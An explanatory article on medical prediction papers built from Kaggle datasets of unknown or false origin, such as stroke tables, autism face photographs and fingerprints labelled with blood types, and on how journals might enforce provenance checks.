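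This method is unlikely to work on the stroke and diabetes tables, because only the owner of the material can complain and nobody knows who collected these records. A photograph can be traced to the person who took it, but a row listing an age, a glucose level and a smoking habit looks like millions of others. The missing provenance is why Gibson and colleagues want the tables removed, but it also makes them harder to remove. A hospital that recognised its own patients could complain, although this would also help to establish where the data came from.

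### Removing, labelling or restricting the files

Kaggle could delete the two files, put a prominent warning on them, or limit who can download them.

| Measure | What it would prevent | What it would not prevent | Cost to students and honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | New downloads from the original pages | Use of copies on other sites or on people's own computers | Broken exercises, and less evidence for people checking old papers |
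| Warning label | Accidental misuse by people who read the page | Use by authors who ignore it | Almost none |
| Restricted access | Casual use for a quick paper | Use of existing copies, or by authors willing to fill in forms | Training or a wait before they can start |

Removing the files from Kaggle would achieve less than it might seem, because users have downloaded each one hundreds of thousands of times and Figshare and Mendeley Data hold similar tables. Students would lose little, since teachers can switch to datasets whose makers openly describe them as synthetic.

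Removing the tables could be a bigger problem for people who investigate papers. When *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper based on photographs, its editors wrote that the dataset "can no longer be verified through its original source". Anyone who now follows a link to the deleted photographs gets an error page with no explanation. Kaggle tells the uploader why it removed a file, but its representative did not answer Retraction Watch's question about how users find out. If Kaggle removes the tables, it should keep their pages online with the original description and the reason for the removal.

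A label would be easy to add, but experience with the stroke file suggests that many authors would ignore it. The file's page already had a warning, and more than 100 peer-reviewed papers used the data anyway. In early July, a new preprint justified using the file by calling it "widely adopted" in machine-learning research. It cited a figure of more than 100 articles, which came from the study that had warned against using the file.

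A label might be most useful to reviewers and editors, who could reject a paper by citing a clear statement from Kaggle instead of investigating the data themselves. The label should read "origin unknown", because Kaggle's planned labels for synthetic data will not help with files that nobody can prove are synthetic. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets for quality and suitability for medical research, and the results could show where such labels are needed.

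Restricted access suits real hospital records better. *MIMIC-IV* is a free database of 364,627 patients from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *i2b2-ML* explains that only approved users can get it, through the research archive PhysioNet and under a data-use agreement. *Comparison of Imputation Strategies for Incomplete Electronic Health Data* describes similar conditions, plus required training, for an older version, *MIMIC-III*. For a COVID-19 dataset on Kaggle, the same paper lists only an account and acceptance of the terms of use.

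PhysioNet's rules protect the privacy of patients whose hospital is publicly known. They would not make the stroke file more trustworthy, and might make it look like a genuine clinical database. If Kaggle applied such rules to all health data, it would also burden researchers who use the site responsibly. *Substance use risk among school going adolescents in India*, for instance, used Kaggle to share anonymised data from its own trial.

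Elizabeth Green, who studies data integrity at the University of the West of England, told Dominy that locking data away is not necessarily the solution. Green cited DermAtlas, an open database of skin conditions that helps doctors diagnose rare cases. A blunt warning label on the two Kaggle tables would preserve nearly all their teaching value, but journals would also have to refuse to publish clinical models built on them.

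### What journals check now

Gibson and colleagues recommend that journals and repositories make provenance reporting mandatory. Many journals already have rules about data, but these mostly concern whether other people can obtain it, which they easily can when a paper uses a public Kaggle file.

In 2026, for example, *PLOS One* published an *Expression of Concern* about a paper on diagnosing colorectal cancer. The editors had found that the paper did not comply with the journal's data availability policy. The corresponding author replied that patient confidentiality and institutional rules prevented sharing. The editors accepted this and added contact details for the IT department at Thai Nguyen National Hospital in Vietnam. The paper had other problems, mainly with its references, but readers know which hospital to ask about the data. An author who used the Kaggle stroke file could have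 satisfied an availability policy by linking to it, but readers would still not know where the patients were treated.

Cenitta, Arjunan and colleagues made a typical statement of this kind in *Deep Learning Based Hybrid Residual Attention and Echo State Network*. In it, they gave a web address for a Kaggle dataset on cardiovascular disease and noted that its licence permits reuse, but did not say who collected the records. Permission to reuse a dataset is not evidence that its contents are true.

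The Medical Republic reports that *Scientific Reports* and PLOS have also introduced policies that require high-quality data and reject fast-churn research, meaning papers produced quickly from ready-made data. It adds that PLOS still published at least one of the 125 models. *PLOS One* also published Ramya Sree and Mohan Kumar's stroke paper in April 2026, two months after the preprint.

Software is unlikely to catch such papers. After an earlier scandal over Kaggle photographs of children supposedly with and without autism, a Springer Nature spokesperson described the publisher's automatic filters to reporters. According to Medical Brief, the filters check for problems such as plagiarism, conflicts of interest and missing trial numbers, and could not have detected the unsuitable dataset. Kersjes said editors and peer reviewers would pick up that kind of problem. The reviewers of the Kaggle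 papers evidently missed it or did not think it mattered.

Many journals also make authors sign a declaration. Retraction Watch's *Guest post* (2026) quotes the usual wording, in which authors accept responsibility for the integrity of the data and state that they had "full access" to it. Anyone who has downloaded the stroke file could honestly claim full access, but they should not vouch for its integrity. A researcher who assumes that a popular dataset must be sound may sign anyway without considering this.

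### What a provenance rule would require

An editor enforcing the proposed rule would first check whether the manuscript says who originally collected the data, where and when, and then compare the manuscript with the download page. The comparison takes a few minutes and would have exposed problems in several of the stroke papers, including those that named clinics in Bangladesh and the one by Dev and colleagues, whose number of records did not match the page.

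The last step would be to find confirmation from someone other than the authors. This could be an article by the team that collected the data, an approval number that an ethics committee recognises, or a reply to an email. It is the slowest step, and a journal might reserve it for papers that recommend using a model on patients.

Without such confirmation, the rule could reward dishonesty. Suppose two teams submit models built on the stroke file. One writes that the source is unknown, and the other falsely writes that the data came from three hospitals in Dhaka between 2015 and 2018. An editor who checks only that every box contains an answer would fail the first team and pass the second.

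False statements about data can get through peer review even when the data have a well-documented source. In *Our dataset does not contain EEG data*, Wolsink (2026) describes finding three papers that claimed to detect deception using EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity from one of Wolsink's public datasets. The dataset contains no EEG recordings. A journal decided on retraction three days after a comment pointed this out. It could act so quickly because the person who had shared the data could explain what they contained. Nobody has come forward to do the same for the Kaggle tables.

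Felix Ritchie, a colleague of Green's, told Dominy that a register of validated, ethical datasets would be a "game changer". Dominy outlines a workflow in which an outside service would certify the data, an accredited registry would protect them with blockchain technology, and authors would submit a certificate with their manuscript. Editors would then have to check only the certificate.

A register could save editors a lot of work, but requiring a certificate for publication would hurt researchers at small hospitals who can't afford one. The blockchain would add little, because it can show that nobody has altered a file since its deposit but not that the patients in it are real. To check that, the outside service would have to contact the hospital and examine a sample of the records.

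Being open about a dataset's problems does not always solve them. In October 2026, Keerthana and Hussain published *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, the study of 1,000 records in which they stated that they could not confirm whether the patients were real. They also had to infer from the measurements which diseases the model was predicting, because the file identified its five groups of people only by number, from 0 to 4. They decided that group 4 most plausibly had a condition related to cystic fibrosis, because its members had high levels of chloride in their sweat.

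Keerthana and Hussain considered whether somebody had generated the groups with a simple rule. They argued against it because no single measurement separated the groups perfectly, the strongest one accounted for only part of the model's performance, and no model reached 100% accuracy. But a programmer could produce all three results by combining several measurements and adding random noise. Their neural network was right about 94.3% of the time and a random forest about 95.5%, but neither figure is evidence about real patients.

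The paper would probably satisfy a rule that only required authors to report what they know about a dataset's origin, but an editor would still have to decide what the authors may claim. Keerthana and Hussain handled this better than most by presenting the work as a comparison of methods and writing that the uncertainty about the data qualified all of their results. However, they used the phrase "genetic disease prediction" in the title.

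## Other health datasets that papers misused

Nobody has traced the stroke and diabetes datasets to their source, so the case against them rests on missing information and strange numbers. Investigators have traced many of the pictures in three image datasets that medical researchers took from Kaggle. This allowed them to show that the medical labels were wrong or had no basis.

### Children's faces from autism websites

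In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, compiled more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces and labelled half of the children autistic and half not. He described the source as "websites devoted to the subject of autism", as quoted in The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*. Tim Kersjes of Springer Nature said the comparison photographs came from across the internet, according to Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted*. Dozens of research teams then trained neural networks to tell the two groups apart.

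A child pictured on an autism website might be autistic, or might be a sibling or a stock photo model. Some children in the comparison group may well be autistic. Dorothy Bishop, an emeritus professor of developmental neuropsychology at Oxford, told The Transmitter that nobody can confirm any of the labels without identifying the children.

Bishop also pointed out that the children have different expressions and face the camera at different angles and in different light, which would hide any real difference between the groups. But a consistent difference between the websites would make the groups easier to tell apart. If 70% of the photographs from autism websites were studio portraits, compared with 30% of the others, a program that ignored the face and labelled only the studio portraits autistic would be right 70% of the time. Differences in image size or background could raise its score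 further. Testing it on photographs held back from training wouldn't reveal the problem, because those came from the same websites.

The idea behind the papers is somewhat plausible. Gail Alvares, who studies autism at the Kids Research Institute Australia, said that a fetus's face and brain develop at around the same time, so differences in one might reflect differences in the other. Testing this requires many carefully controlled photographs, taken with consent, of children whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed. Bishop and Alvares said that even then, doctors can't diagnose autism from a face.

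Springer Nature came across Piosenka's photographs in late 2025 through two unrelated papers that had used them. Its integrity team was about to investigate one when Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, reported the other for "tortured phrases", odd substitutes for standard terms that can be a sign of machine-written text. The team then searched the publisher's whole catalogue and decided to retract 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters and take down the text of all but one, leaving only a retraction note and details such as the title and authors. By March 2026 it had nearly finished.

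A Kaggle user had objected to the collection in a comment years earlier. Piosenka replied that the pictures were already public and that helping to detect autism early was about as ethical as one could be. Alvares disagreed, saying that people who post a picture online have not necessarily agreed to its use in research. By May 2022 Kaggle had removed the collection for breaking its terms of service, but Piosenka uploaded the files to Google Drive, and two other users posted what appear to be copies on Kaggle. The copies disappeared only after The Transmitter asked Google about them.

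The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cite some version of the photographs. Dominy describes them as over 90 papers that had "incorporated the bad data", which is a stronger claim because a paper can cite a dataset without using it. But a citation search also misses papers that used the photographs without citing them.

Other publishers were less thorough than Springer Nature. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) put expressions of concern on 25 articles, and Elsevier and PLOS retracted some of theirs. Wiley had retracted two of its three papers in 2023 as part of an unrelated investigation. According to Medical Brief, dozens of papers from other publishers still had no notice in March 2026.

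Springer Nature decided to retract the whole group of papers, but chose to review the stroke and diabetes papers case by case. The difference is partly justified, because a paper that used the stroke table only to compare algorithms might still have some value, while any use of the children's photographs, even for that purpose, was without consent.

### The "droopy" stroke photographs

The creator of a Kaggle folder called "droopy" described it as 1,024 images of "different patients" who had had a stroke. It includes pictures of Sylvester Stallone as Rambo and on a red carpet. Retraction Watch reports that George Clooney, Angelina Jolie and Daniel Craig each appear more than once, often in duplicates of the same picture, and that the folder includes infants. According to the page, the images were for educational purposes.

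In December 2025 *Scientific Reports* published a paper that used this folder and a second Kaggle image set to train a model for detecting strokes in real time. The paper presented the model as a way to allow "rapid clinical intervention". Gibson found it among the first Google Scholar results for "Kaggle" and "stroke". Barnett and Gibson used reverse image searches and found that many of the photographs showed people with Bell's palsy. The journal first added an editor's note about the reliability of the data.

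The Bell's palsy photographs in the folder are a more serious medical problem than the celebrity photographs. Bell's palsy and stroke can both make one side of the face droop. Bell's palsy usually weakens the forehead as well, while a stroke usually spares it, because each side of the forehead receives signals from both halves of the brain. Doctors use this difference to help decide whether someone needs emergency treatment. A model trained on photographs of Bell's palsy labelled as stroke would probably fail to distinguish the two, and might even treat a weak forehead as a sign of stroke. The paper's tests could not reveal this error if the test photographs had the same wrong labels.

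Anyone could see without statistics that something was wrong with this folder, but researchers don't seem to be more careful when the data are images. Ben Van Calster's work on COVID-19 prediction models found a high risk of bias in most of them, and the image-based models had the worst problems with data quality.

### Fingerprints and blood types

Since 2023, more than a dozen journal articles and conference papers have reported that a neural network can determine a person's blood type from a fingerprint. Some reported accuracy above 90%. One, in the Elsevier journal *Franklin Open*, called the method a "non-invasive, pain free, and efficient alternative" to existing tests. If a hospital relied on the method for a transfusion, an incorrect blood type could kill the patient.

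The papers used several Kaggle collections of fingerprints sorted by blood type. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) reports that Lars Kooijman, an engineer at Monash University, and Stephanie Summersby, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales, suspected that the prints all came from one older collection. To check, they computed a hash of each image, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single pixel almost always changes the hash. More than 6,000 of the images matched the older collection exactly, according to 自由時報's *AI靠指紋測血型研究爆疑雲 逾10篇論文原始資料竟無血型紀錄* (2026).

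Shehu, Ruiz-Garcia and colleagues released the fingerprint collection in 2018 and described it in *Sokoto Coventry Fingerprint Dataset*. It has ten prints from each of 600 African adults, and each file name gives the person's number and sex, the hand and the finger. The dataset has no blood types, and Vasile Palade, one of its creators, confirmed that the team never recorded any.

The blood types seem to have come from a clustering algorithm, which groups images by visual similarity without any information about the people. Somebody apparently had it make eight groups and named them after the eight common blood types. Some of the files still had "Cluster" in their names. A neural network can easily learn to reproduce these groups, because everything that determined the label is visible in the image. An accuracy above 90% is therefore unsurprising, and would be just as easy to achieve if the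 groups had any other names.

Anyone who matches the Kaggle images to the originals can also use the original file names to group the prints by person and check whether each person's labels agree. A person has only one blood type, so all ten of their prints should have the same label. If an algorithm assigned prints at random to eight equal groups, the chance of one person's ten prints all being in the same group would be about one in 134 million. Prints from the same person resemble each other somewhat, so the real chance would be higher, but many of the 600 people would almost certainly end up with several blood types.

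Sanivarapu Prasanth Vaidya, a lead author of the *Franklin Open* paper, acknowledged that the team had neither taken the fingerprints nor tested anyone's blood, and said it had used the data "in good faith". Kooijman and Summersby want the papers retracted because they were "produced under false pretence with fake data". The labels look fake, but the fingerprints are real, and the team may have believed the labels.

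Kaggle removed seven of the collections after a complaint. Phelan (2026) reports in *AI Studies Claiming Fingerprints Reveal Blood Type Used Bad Data* that, in late November 2026, Elsevier was investigating, and IEEE was evaluating the conference papers it had published.

Phelan also describes a 2024 study in which researchers at GMERS Medical College in Gujarat, India, took fingerprints and blood from 224 people and found no correlation between fingerprint patterns and blood types. A study that small could miss a weak relationship, particularly for rare blood types, and a neural network could use finer details than the patterns doctors describe. But a relationship strong enough to identify blood types with 90% accuracy would probably have shown up among 224 people.

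### Good data and mass-produced papers

Researchers can also produce worthless results from data that are well documented and correctly labelled. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, looked for signs of this in papers based on 36 major health datasets. They counted the papers that named each dataset in the title or abstract, and used the counts from 2014 to 2022 to forecast those for 2023 to 2025. They examined a dataset further if its 2025 count was above the forecast's range of uncertainty.

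Nine datasets stood out, with a combined 7,655 papers about them in 2022 and 23,005 in 2025, which was 11,577 more than forecast.

| Dataset | Contents | Access | Papers in 2025 as a multiple of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER | US public health statistics, including deaths | Open | 17.4 |
| TriNetX | Patient records from a network of hospitals | Institutional licence | 8.0 |
| FAERS | Reports of side effects sent to the US drug regulator | Open | 5.6 |
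| FinnGen | Genetic and health data from Finland | Application, but some summary results are open | 5.5 |
| Global Burden of Disease | Estimates of illness and death by country | Open | 3.2 |
| CHARLS | Survey of older people in China | Application | 2.9 |
| NHANES | US survey with medical examinations | Open | 2.4 |
| UK Biobank | Genetic and health data from British volunteers | Application, but some summary results are open | 2.3 |
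| MIMIC | Intensive-care records from a Boston hospital | Approved users | 2.3 |

For comparison, the median multiple across the datasets was 1.2, and papers that mentioned "genomics" grew by a factor of 1.4.

The extra papers are not necessarily bad. AI tools also help honest researchers write faster, and a forecast based on past growth can't account for a dataset suddenly becoming useful to more people. But the titles suggest that many authors were filling in a template. "Trends" appeared in 20% of the titles based on CDC WONDER in 2022 and in 69% in 2025. Papers on genomics showed no comparable change. Reporting guidelines encourage authors to name the type of study in the title, which explains some harmless repetition but not the use of "trends".

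GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) describes the usual template, which links one predictor to one disease in one population. A paper mill can use this template to produce false findings without inventing any data. NHANES includes hundreds of measurements. Suppose a mill tests 100 of them against each of 20 diseases, and none of the 2,000 pairs is actually related. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one unrelated pair in 20 passes by chance, so around 100 pairs will look like discoveries, and the mill can write a paper about each one. Dividing the threshold by 2,000 to account for all the tests would probably eliminate every false finding, but someone who reads about only one pair doesn't know that the mill tested the others.

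Permissive access surely makes this kind of exploitation easier, as Spick and colleagues argue, but their own figures suggest that it is not the main cause. Researchers need permission to use TriNetX, CHARLS and MIMIC, yet the number of papers based on each more than doubled, while the number based on The Cancer Genome Atlas, which offers much of its data openly, fell by about a fifth. A simple table suited to one-predictor papers may matter as much as a free download. The growth in MIMIC papers is also a reason to doubt that making Kaggle users apply for access would prevent poor research, although it might deter the most casual users.

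Spick and colleagues report that publishers have started to discourage submissions that rely on open health data. *Scientific Reports* and PLOS, for example, have policies against fast-churn research, as The Medical Republic described. Such limits save editors from reading hundreds of similar manuscripts, but a blanket limit would also turn away careful epidemiologists, who use NHANES because it is good. It could also make hospitals and governments less willing to share data if sharing no longer led to publications.

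Journals could follow a better model from genetics, where researchers once published many associations that nobody could reproduce. Geneticists responded by adopting much stricter significance thresholds, pooling several datasets, and registering their plans before the analysis. Journals could ask for these safeguards from authors who use open health data, and reject papers for lacking them rather than for their choice of dataset. Until journals do, the GRADE Working Group, which develops methods for rating medical evidence, advises systematic reviewers to be suspicious of formulaic titles, unregistered analyses and implausibly large effects.

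### What a provenance checklist would catch

These cases and the two Kaggle tables have four main faults between them.

| Fault | Where it occurred | Would a provenance checklist catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown origin | Stroke and diabetes tables, many "droopy" photographs | Yes, if authors answer honestly |
| Wrong or missing labels | Autism photographs, "droopy" photographs, fingerprints | Sometimes, if it asks who made the diagnosis and how |
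| Lack of consent | Autism photographs, probably the "droopy" photographs | Usually, if an editor reads the answer |
| Misuse of good data | The nine datasets with a surge of papers | No |

A checklist is best at exposing an unknown origin, because the author has to name a hospital or leave the space blank. Problems with labels are harder to expose. TRIPOD+AI requires authors to report how the outcome was assessed, and Vaidya's team could not have done that for blood type without contacting whoever uploaded the fingerprints. That requirement might have stopped an honest team, but the uploader could have replied that a laboratory did the tests. A checklist also can't replace comparing files and asking one of the original researchers, which is how Kooijman and Summersby uncovered the problem.

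The autism photographs could have scored better than the stroke table, since Piosenka described where the pictures came from and how he collected them. An editor who only counted completed answers would have seen a fairly well-documented dataset and missed that the "diagnosis" was the website on which a photograph appeared. The consent question has a similar weakness, because an author can reply, as Piosenka did, that public pictures need no approval.

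A provenance checklist would not catch papers mass-produced from NHANES or MIMIC. To catch them, editors would have to ask how many associations the authors tested and whether they had chosen the reported one in advance.

### How common the problem is

Nobody knows how many medical prediction models depend on data of unknown or false origin. The closest evidence comes from reviews of two diseases, and it is only indirect.

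*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) examined 213 studies. Collections on Kaggle were the most common source of scans, at about 30.5%, ahead of the BraTS competition datasets at 21.1% and hospitals' own scans at 18.8%. This shows how much the field relies on Kaggle, but not how much of the data is bad, since a Kaggle collection may be a copy of scans from a well-documented hospital study. The 16 studies (7.5%) that did not name their dataset are more worrying in one respect, because readers can't check where the scans came from.

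Few teams in the review were likely to notice a problem. Only 40 of the 213 studies tested their model on a separate dataset, and most of those used another public collection, which could share scans with the first. The studies that reported an AUC averaged 0.96, and nearly all of them used Kaggle data to classify scans. Scores that high could come from an easy task, since a large tumour can be obvious on a scan, or from leaked or badly chosen images. Brak and colleagues did not examine the scans, so their figures don't show which explanation is right.

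Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, reviewed 169 kidney disease studies, of which about 60 appear to have used the same table of 400 people, from a repository at the University of California, Irvine. That table is better documented than the Kaggle stroke file, because its listing names the Indian hospital that supplied the records. The problem is that all the papers based on it still cover only those 400 people. Suleiman and colleagues recorded which studies shared data so that readers would not mistake repeated analyses of one file for independent confirmation.

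All the studies based on public benchmark files like this one identified people who already had kidney disease instead of predicting future outcomes, as did 72% of all the studies in the review. Only four of the 169 studies tested a model on an independent group of patients, and the reviewers rated no study as having a low overall risk of bias. Most of these faults lie in how researchers used the data, and would remain even if every file's origin were fully documented.

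A dataset can be reliable even if it is on Kaggle or many people use it. The original fingerprint collection has been on Kaggle since 2018 with named creators, who could answer when somebody finally asked about blood types. The BraTS scans have expert annotations, and researchers reuse them because a shared test makes their results easier to compare. Popularity is not evidence of quality, though, as the stroke table shows. A researcher still has to read the description and, if it is vague, write to the people who made the file.

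A proper estimate would require taking a random sample of published prediction models and tracing the data behind each one. A random sample of Kaggle datasets would not provide this estimate, because most files probably never appear in a medical journal, while one bad file can appear in a hundred papers. By early December 2026, Gibson's team did not appear to have published results from its follow-up study of prediction models.
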